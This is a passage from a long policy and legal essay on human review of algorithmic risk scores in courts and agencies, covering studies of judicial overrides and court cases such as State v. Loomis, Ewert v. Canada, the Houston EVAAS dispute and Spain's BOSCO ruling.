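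The most serious objection is that nobody can foresee every case. The Canadian guidance acknowledges that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development, and it tells departments to review their assessments regularly. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that departments record complaints and overrides and use them to find and correct problems. That would help the next applicant with the same problem, but the defendant who missed his hearing because he was in the hospital still needs someone to review his case. Prior approval can't replace that review, but it can require the agency to show, before it starts using the system, that the reviewer will have the time and the power to change the result.

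## Whether officials and judges with the last word change the outcome

Prior approval can guarantee that a reviewer has the power to change a result, but not that the reviewer will use it well. Researchers have used records going back to 2000 to study how often judges and officials depart from a score, and whether outcomes improve when they do. The override rate alone doesn't show whether overrides help, because a clerk who never overrides the software may be rubber-stamping it or may be accepting correct results, and a judge who overrides it every day is acting independently but may be making more mistakes than the software would.

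### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 150 are wrong, so it is 85 percent accurate. Officials override 100 of the recommendations, correcting 40 errors but reversing 60 correct recommendations. The number of correct outcomes falls from 850 to 830, or 83 percent.

These officials have some skill at spotting wrong recommendations. Of every 100 they overrode, 40 were wrong, compared with about 15 in 100 picked at random. That isn't enough to improve accuracy, because overriding a yes-or-no recommendation helps only if the official is right more than half the time.

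| How officials choose what to override | Overrides | Errors fixed | Correct results spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| At random | 100 | 15 | 85 | 78% |
| With some skill | 100 | 40 | 60 | 83% |
| Only when very sure | 20 | 16 | 4 | 86.2% |

Officials who rarely override the software can therefore do more good than colleagues who catch more than twice as many errors. Overriding well also gets harder as the software becomes more accurate. If only 50 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, officials would have to be ten times better than chance at finding errors to break even.

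This arithmetic counts every mistake equally, which is a value judgment. Suppose each of the 40 corrections kept a harmless person out of jail and each of the 60 new errors led to a missed court date. The overrides would then be worthwhile to anyone who thinks a missed court date is less than two-thirds as bad as a needless jailing. Overrides are even harder to assess when a decision has more than two possible outcomes. An Australian aged care delegate with an override could correctly reject level 3 for someone but choose another wrong level.

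### How far judges follow a score

In July 2002 Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud felonies. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of prison or jail, or at least shorten their time there. If someone scored below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment."

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used the state's felony sentencing records from around the time of the change, mainly fiscal years 2000 to 2004. They compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who differed little except in the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be in prison or jail after sentencing, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The tick clearly mattered, yet fewer than half of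 the people with one got the alternative punishment. Its influence also appeared to decline over time. (Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, so some of the discretion belonged to prosecutors.)

A recommendation can have an effect separate from that of the score behind it. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within a day of an arrested person's arrival in jail, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. Judges could already hear whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A law of June 2011 added a recommendation that people at low or moderate risk not have to post money, but the formula for the score stayed the same.

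Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 50 percent among defendants who did get one. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law required officers to mention them. After allowing for that, Albright attributed an increase of 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Judges could still disagree with the recommendation. About 90 percent of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, but only 32 percent of all defendants had been spared money bail before the law, so even after a 50 percent increase, judges still required it from many who qualified.

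The most detailed figures on disagreement come from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, rejecting 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

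An override rate alone doesn't show how much a score influences judges, because a judge who follows the score might have made the same decision without it. Measuring that influence requires an experiment, and Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). For two and a half years, chance determined whether the judge at a defendant's first hearing saw the PSA. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results and described the trial as the first of its kind.

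*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis, covers 1,891 hearings from the trial's interim data. Judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which costs the defendant nothing. Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it in 75.5 percent of cases, and judges who did not see it made the decision it would have recommended in 69.9 percent. The PSA therefore changed only about one decision in 18, so the agreement rate alone overstates its influence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the court evidence, reports that judges with the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but that figure is for the judges who did not see it.

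A high rate of agreement between a lender's decisions and a score is therefore not enough to show that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, which is the test in the SCHUFA judgment.

### Whether their departures help

Researchers can't easily tell whether a judge was right to override an algorithm and detain someone, because they can't observe whether that defendant would have come to court if released.

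Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone up to a given score, so their cases showed roughly how people with those scores behave when free. The researchers could then estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released as many people as each judge did but chosen which ones. Matching the number matters because a strict judge will usually see less misconduct among the people she releases, even if her judgment is poor.

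On this test, the overrides raised misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by flipping a coin. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience and politics, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

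The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the skilled 10 percent, which makes it hard to let only those judges override.

The study is also a limited test of judges in general, because judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little. If the shoplifter had missed his earlier court date because he was in the hospital, the judge would probably have decided before anyone could mention it. The study therefore shows that judges do worse than a formula when working from a written report, but it is much weaker evidence about hearings in which someone argues with the judge.

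The Dane County trial suggests the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A judge can require cash from someone who would have behaved if released on a signature, or release on a signature someone who then misses court or is arrested. The first kind can't be observed directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often judges make it with and without the PSA. Suppose each set of judges sees 1,000 defendants. Both groups of defendants should include about the same number who would behave if released on a signature, though nobody knows that number. If one set of judges releases 580 people who behave and the other releases 560, the first must have required cash from about 20 fewer people who would have behaved without it.

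The PSA did not make judges' decisions noticeably more accurate. It changed individual decisions, but the overall rate of cash bail stayed at about 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have done worse than the judges for missed court dates and new violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judges, although it dated from 2024 or earlier and current models are far more capable.

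Algorithms beat most judges in one place and lost to them in another. Strictness probably explains part of the difference. The Dane County recommendation called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the judges, so it was bound to burden more people who would have behaved without it. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. A score can rank defendants well by risk even when the recommendation attached to it is too harsh, and judges who override the recommendation may be correcting a mistake by the people who set the threshold.

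In Virginia, judges often departed from the risk score deliberately. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as high risk, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, as sentencing law allows. Stevenson and Doleac found that the score made people under 23 about 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, relative to older defendants, and that the gap would have been 15 points if judges had fully followed the score. They found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, and no change in the overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the score strictly would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Whether the judges' departures helped depends on whether one agrees that youth is a reason for mercy.

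### Hotline screeners, clerks and immigration officers

Evidence from agencies is thinner and more uneven. The most encouraging study comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers who answer a child-abuse hotline see a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

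They could do this because they had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score. But a "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the software should have calculated. The study shows that people can notice when a score doesn't fit the file, which is easier than noticing that a correctly calculated score is a bad forecast.

In Poland's job centers, by contrast, clerks' power to overrule software hardly affected results. From 2014 until Poland dropped the system in 2019, the software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. The low rate doesn't show how many of the categories were wrong. By the arithmetic above,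 a clerk who overrides 1 case in 100 may be choosing those cases very well or not checking the categories at all.

Officials may also keep following a tool after someone changes its advice. Albright cites David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation. When ICE stopped its tool from recommending release, the release rate fell by half. ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of removing the recommendation. Still, whoever edits such a tool can probably change many decisions without giving officers any orders.

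### What happens in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers can give everyone the same case and know the right answer. Ben Green, who wants agencies to prove that oversight works rather than assume it, tested it with Yiling Chen in 2019. They asked members of the public to predict how real defendants would behave, with or without a risk score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the score alone. The score also affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high.

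Many other experiments have produced the same ordering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decisions rather than creative work. Adding the AI raised performance when the person was better, but adding the person lowered it when the AI was better. As models improve, more agencies will have an AI that is better than the person checking it, so a human check that helps today could later cause errors even if the checker works in the same way.

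These experiments are limited because the participants in Green and Chen's study were not judges, had only a short description to work from, and did not send anyone to jail. Experiments often find that people trust a machine too much, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the court studies show no sign of this. Judges have tenure or an election to think about, have years of practice, and are used to being asked to disagree as part of their job. The Polish clerks had none of these, and their behavior looks more like automation bias.

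### What moves the result

#### The cost of disagreeing

Albright's explanation for Kentucky is that a recommendation to release someone reduces the blame on the judge if that person then commits a crime, because the judge can point to the law behind the recommendation. This gave judges real political protection, even though the paperwork for departing from a recommendation was trivial and a reason as short as "flight risk" was enough.

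Stevenson and Doleac also suspect that low scores on Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders gave judges cover for leniency. The state designed the tool only to permit longer sentences for people at high risk, yet sentences for rape fell on average. High scores can also give judges cover for harshness. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. After the vote they returned to their earlier practice, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

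Virginia judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the state's guidelines, and they stay inside them about 80 percent of the time. The risk score only widened the range of sentences that counted as compliant, so a judge could ignore a recommended diversion and send the person to jail under the ordinary guideline without explanation. This may be why fewer than half of the recommended diversions happened. New Jersey's rule that a judge must explain a departure in writing should therefore raise agreement with recommendations, but none of these studies suggests that it would raise accuracy.

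#### Information the software lacks

Supporters of human judgment often argue that judges can consider facts outside the algorithm's data. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who used such facts well with those who did not. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In practice, the less successful judges also relied too heavily on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They became more likely to detain people with low risk scores after hearing about a different defendant who had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

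More information helped some judges but misled most. Adding explanations to the software's answers is not a reliable remedy either. Sargeant and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was right.

#### Time

Overworked officials presumably check less, and the Polish reports support this. But none of the court studies varied the workload, so nobody knows how many more errors a judge would catch with ten minutes per case instead of three. Vos's prediction that a judge facing 1,000 machine recommendations would end up approving them is plausible but untested. Giving some officials fewer files would test the effect of workload, and may be the cheapest experiment in the field.

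#### Who benefits

Overrides affect some groups more than others. In Virginia, judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had most influence, partly because of this difference in leniency and partly because Black defendants had higher scores. In the mid-Atlantic city, people whom judges detained against a recommendation to release were more often nonwhite, homeless or without a phone. They also had longer records, so these figures alone don't prove bias. An agency that only counts its overrides would miss these patterns, so it needs to record the direction of each override and whom it affected.

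### What this does to the four views

People who want a human to make the final decision can now show that judges mostly don't rubber-stamp scores, and that hotline workers noticed a fault even though they had no procedure for catching it. Their case on accuracy has weakened, because the mid-Atlantic results make it hard to argue that a judge with a few minutes and a form will usually improve on the score. Their better argument comes from Virginia, where judges were deliberately lenient with young defendants. A legislature could write that leniency into the formula, but the judges applied it without waiting for a legislature to act.

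The evidence supports making recommendations binding on officials only in places like the mid-Atlantic city. If Dane County had made its recommendation binding, about a third of defendants would have had to post cash, compared with a quarter under the judges. If Allegheny County had done so, workers would have had to act on scores that the software had miscalculated. Angelova and colleagues studied a score that researchers could check against later outcomes, so their findings can't justify Australia's ban on aged care overrides.

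These studies are mostly indirect evidence about systems in which a machine decides first, because they examine people who see a recommendation before the decision takes effect. They do suggest that human reviewers need relevant facts the algorithm didn't have. The better bail judges used such facts, and an appellant can supply them. Even then, reviewers may not judge appeals well. An appeal officer who fears contradicting the software might defer to it, as the Polish clerks did.

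This evidence most strengthens the case for control before a tool is used. The same kind of tool helped, did nothing or did harm depending on the threshold, the office and the people involved, so an agency can't rely on results from elsewhere. Local development and testing don't guarantee the expected result either. Virginia built its score from local data, tried an early version in six court circuits and revised it, but still didn't get the fall in reoffending that researchers had expected.

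Testing also has to affect the decision to adopt. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would print the PSA for eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, once random assignment had ended. The first published analysis came out in December 2020. The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), is dated January 2024, when the county had already been using the score routinely for four years.

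### A trial that could settle it

The missing experiment would compare, on real cases, algorithmic results that an official can override with results that are binding. Courts can't easily run it, because judges can't set aside their duty to decide cases for the sake of research. Australia's home care program could, if Parliament restored the override for a trial period. In a random half of assessments, the delegate could change the funding level and would have to record why. In the other half, the algorithm's result would stand, subject to the usual review. A panel of geriatricians would then assess a sample from both halves without knowing which half each case came from or what funding level the person had received.

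If the panel agreed more often with the delegates, the override would be worthwhile. If it agreed equally often with both, the government's argument for consistency would be stronger, at least for this tool. The trial should run for a year or more, because Virginia's judges changed their habits over time, and it should track spending and who benefited. Officials could also mix in invented files with deliberate errors to measure directly how many mistakes a busy delegate catches, without harming anyone.

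## Whether an appeal can reach an error inside the score

If an official accepts a wrong score, the person it describes has to find the error and then persuade someone else that it mattered. A database may list a charge that prosecutors have dropped, or the software may add up the points incorrectly. The formula may also contradict the law, or may never have worked for people like the one being scored. Courts have found factual errors much easier to deal with than faulty formulas.

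### Eric Loomis's sentence

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five crimes connected to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors said he had driven the car during the shooting, while Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea deal still allowed the judge to consider them. The two convictions carried up to 17 and a half years in prison.

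Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses an interview and the defendant's criminal file to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new offense, and a violent offense. Loomis's scores were high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

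Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued before the Supreme Court of Wisconsin that the scores had violated his right to due process in three ways.

He first argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret. The justices replied that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, so he could correct any wrong answers and point to other facts that made the scores look mistaken. This is a fair reply about wrong facts, but it doesn't help a defendant if the tool gives correct facts the wrong weight. He may know that the tool counted 12 arrests, but he can't tell whether they raised his score from 5 to 9 or made no difference.

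Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS describes groups. The justices agreed that the tool cannot identify a particular high-risk person, and that a sentence based mainly on it would raise constitutional problems. But they thought a judge who weighed the score along with other information would know more about the individual. They noted that the corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10 percent of cases.

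Loomis's third argument was that COMPAS took his gender into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis believed that the tool treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each offender with others of the same gender. Without knowing which account was correct, the justices approved the use of gender, holding that it made the scores more accurate in either case and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on it.

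Loomis lost, but the justices limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor can it be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with COMPAS scores has to carry these warnings:

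- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet completed a study validating the tool for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
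- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, rather than for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply to someone like Loomis. A judge may use the score to help assess whether he can live safely in the community, but not to determine whether he goes to prison. When the choice is between probation and prison, those are nearly the same question. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, though the two look the same in a transcript.

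### Proving that the score mattered

After Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight." Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

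Two judges could send Loomis to prison for different reasons and leave identical transcripts. One might decide on prison before reaching the COMPAS scores, while the other leans toward probation until she sees three high ratings. If both then cite the crime, his history and the scores, the transcripts won't show that only the second judge imprisoned him because of COMPAS. In Wisconsin the defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a judge relied on something improper, but only the judge can say whether that happened. Even an honest judge may get this wrong, because it is hard to know what you would have decided without a score you have already seen. It took nearly 1,900 hearings in the Dane County trial to measure a score's influence, and an appeal court has only one to examine.

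Requiring judges to give independent reasons makes it even harder to correct an error in the score on appeal. The requirement should make judges think about the sentence apart from the score, but the appeal court will then uphold the sentence on those reasons, even if the score was wrong.

The justices had a serious argument for allowing the scores. Judges already predict, often by intuition, whether offenders will commit more crimes, and the justices wanted them to have better information. Overturning every sentence in which a judge mentioned a score might also lead judges to use scores without mentioning them.

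Critics doubt that the warnings will work. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also called *State v. Loomis*, argues that the warnings tell judges to be skeptical without telling them how skeptical to be. A judge who doesn't know how the tool works, or how serious the criticisms are, cannot discount a score by the right amount. The comment also cites research on anchoring, the tendency for a number people have seen to pull their later judgments toward it. It argues that courts would do better to exclude tools with secret methods, or to restrict them until more studies exist. Judges often depart from scores, but that doesn't show they discount them correctly.

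Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court itself had not understood COMPAS. The court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief, and when the justices repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked, they got few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That discussion would show if a judge had misread the score, though it would not prove what influenced the judge's decision.

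The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision still governs in that state but does not bind others. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court would not decide a due process objection to a risk assessment because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. A defendant who learns about a tool's flaws only after sentencing may therefore be too late to raise them on appeal.

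### A duty to check the tool

The Wisconsin justices responded to the missing local study with a warning, but in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada treated a similar gap as a breach of the law. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and he argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The majority held that the service had broken this duty by continuing to use the tools without checking them, although it had long known about the concern.

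Ewert had to show that the prison service had not done enough to find out whether the tools worked. He did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong or that a particular official would have decided differently without them. This approach avoids the problem that defeated Loomis and is probably the most promising way to challenge a formula in court.

This kind of challenge depends on having a statute like Canada's, because the court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. Eighteen years after he first complained, he won only a declaration that the correctional service had broken the law, which did not itself change his scores or any decision about him.

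### The teachers who could not check their scores

American teachers had more success with a constitutional claim in 2017. Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, software made by SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five ratings. A teacher with a score of –2.01 got the lowest rating and a teacher with –1.99 got the next one up, though an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between them.

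In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

Texas law gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing with a representative, the right to cross-examine witnesses and a chance to address the school board. But these protections would not reveal a miscalculated score. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) states that SAS kept its software secret even from the school district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores.

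Even a teacher who found a mistake in her score would not have had it corrected promptly. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. Smith held that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. He wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm prevented a fair hearing, the remedy was to overturn the agency's policy, and he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets.

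The district argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. The same argument had helped defeat Loomis, but Smith found it unbelievable given the district's policies. An agency that puts its policy in writing leaves much better evidence of a score's influence than a judge does. The teachers could point to a written target, a new ground for dismissal, and letters that cited value-added scores, while Loomis had only the record of one judge's reasoning.

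The teachers also had less to prove than Loomis, who had to undermine a sentence that a judge had already imposed. They wanted to prevent future dismissals, so they had to show a realistic threat to their jobs and enough evidence to justify a trial. Smith's inference was perhaps stronger than the district's figures supported, since only 20 to 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective left each year between 2011 and 2014.

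The teachers lost their argument that EVAAS was a poor way to measure teaching. To win on that claim, they had to show that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers, and one of their experts conceded that the scores were related to students' progress on tests. Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools." His ruling therefore offered teachers protection against a score that SAS had miscalculated, but not against a correctly calculated score that was unfair to a good teacher.

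The two sides settled in October 2017 without a trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the Houston union's national organization, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### People who never learn about the score

Loomis and the Houston teachers at least knew there was a score to challenge, but many people do not. The Australian Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 federal agencies and found that four of them (17 percent) disclosed their use of automated decision-making. Some of the other 19 may have had nothing to disclose, but an applicant cannot tell an agency that uses no automation from one that hasn't mentioned it.

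A duty to notify people may not help them if they cannot enforce it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined 49 documents on AI policy from 19 American states, most of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina's government on AI. Since August 2025 a state policy has required agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but by its own terms the policy creates no enforceable rights. If an agency doesn't send the notice, the person can't use the policy to demand it and will probably never know it was missing.

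A plan the state published in July 2026 recommends that, by March 2027, people be told when AI plays a part in deciding their eligibility for benefits. The plan is only advisory, and Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in force that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct a state decision made with AI.

People in North Carolina can still use the ordinary appeals. Someone who loses public assistance can go to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court, and can look at the case file. But someone who doesn't know about the AI has little reason to ask about it. The researchers studied rules and spoke to policymakers, not claimants, so they can't say how often agencies fail to give notice or how many people an AI error has harmed.

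Governments can also withdraw notice requirements quickly. A 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement, M-25-21, dropped both requirements but kept appeals, so an agency may have to offer an appeal to someone who doesn't know what there is to appeal. Colorado passed a firmer law in May 2026 that gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and it takes effect in January 2027.

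### The European right to an explanation

European law gives people a stronger right to find out how a score was produced. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman it calls CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score it sent her suggested very good credit, so the explanation did not account for the refusal.

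An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had to give CK a better explanation or a better reason for withholding one. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK challenged that decision in court, where an expert advised that she needed her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check this information, she would also need a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the six months before and after her own.

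The EU judges ruled that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A company can't meet this duty by sending a complicated formula or describing every step in detail. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, a court could tell the shoplifter that his score would have been lower without the pending charge, and he would then know to check whether the charge was still pending.

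The European judges' approach to trade secrets falls between those of the two American cases. Loomis's judge could use a secret score, while the Houston ruling threatened to stop the school district from using one. In Europe, the company must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This lets someone independent examine how the score was calculated, although Abrahamson's account of the *Loomis* hearing suggests that judges may need an expert to understand what they find.

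The right to an explanation has limits. A plain-language explanation can be wrong, as CK had good reason to suspect, and a person who can't see the formula may be unable to tell. The judges did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal. The right also covers only automated decisions, though since the SCHUFA judgment these can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. CK was still trying to get her explanation more than five years after winning the right to it.

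Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the idea to decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems. It entitles those who suffer serious effects to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Loomis needed an explanation of the system's role, but under Article 86 it would come from the decision-maker, as the trial judge's account did in his case. Like the rest of the Act, the article probably does not cover simple rule-based systems.

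Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the postponement of the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 does not cover it. But the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is postponed, so people will probably get little use from the article before December 2027.

### The code behind Spain's electricity discount

Spain's Supreme Court has gone further for software that the state owns. In 2009 Spain created an electricity discount for poorer households, and the government expected about five million to benefit. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the rules and had everyone register again by the end of 2018, according to FSFE (2026), a free-software campaign group. A program called BOSCO checked who still qualified. Civio, a transparency group, asked for the program's source code in 2018.

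According to the judgment of Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), Civio received one document describing what the program did and how, and another listing typical applicants and how the program would treat each of them, instead of the code. A lower court thought this was enough to see whether BOSCO worked correctly, and added that anyone who disagreed with a refusal could appeal. Civio argued that BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and had asked large families for consent that the rules did not require, and that only the code would show whether there were more errors.

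Civio had the stronger argument. A specification describes what the programmers meant to build, so it can't show where the actual program differs. Test cases find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. An appeal might get one widow her discount without anyone noticing that the program was refusing others for the same reason.

The Supreme Court ordered the government to release BOSCO's code in September 2025. According to Civio (2025), the judges stressed that the program decided automatically and gave no reasons, and that an error would have a "multiplier effect" that a clerk's occasional slip would not. No independent authority was checking such programs. The judges gave less weight to copyright because the state owned the program and was not selling it. They accepted that publishing code can create security risks, but said courts must weigh those risks in each case and that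 outside scrutiny can also help find and fix weaknesses.

The ruling helps groups like Civio more than it helps a person with a refusal letter, who probably can't read code or wait seven years. It concerned a request for public information, so it did not award anyone a discount. Its reasoning about ownership would also be less useful against a commercial product like COMPAS.

The Spanish article *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that governments should have to be as open about their algorithms as about regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. Australia's home care program is a good example of why this openness is needed, because its published rules left out some of the equations that helped decide people's funding.

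### Which disclosures make an error findable

How useful a disclosure is depends on the error someone is looking for:

| What the person or their adviser can see | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| That an agency used an algorithm | The notices North Carolina requires | No error, but a reason to ask questions |
| A general description | The guides Houston gave its teachers | Rarely an error in a particular score |
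| The facts entered about the person | Loomis's 21 answers | A wrong fact |
| How different facts would change the result | The explanation CK might receive | Which wrong facts matter, and sometimes a strange rule |
| The facts and the complete formula | The PSA's table of points | A miscalculation, or a rule that contradicts the law |
| The source code | BOSCO | A programming fault that affects many people |
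| Tests of accuracy for different groups | The research missing in Ewert's case | A formula that works badly for some people |

Public registers and general descriptions are the easiest for agencies to publish, but they seldom help anyone find a mistake. Showing people the facts entered about them costs little and need not reveal a trade secret, so agencies seem to have little reason to refuse. Tests on different groups are more expensive, and no individual can carry them out, which is why the duty in *Ewert* is valuable.

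A defendant who finds an error still has to show that it affected the outcome. Appeal courts could remove much of this difficulty by sending the case to a different judge when a score proves materially wrong. The new judge would see the corrected score and not the old one, so nobody would have to work out what the first judge was thinking. This would require another hearing, but in a case like Loomis's that is a small burden compared with six years in prison.

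## Whether automated administrative decisions carry recourse comparable to a court appeal

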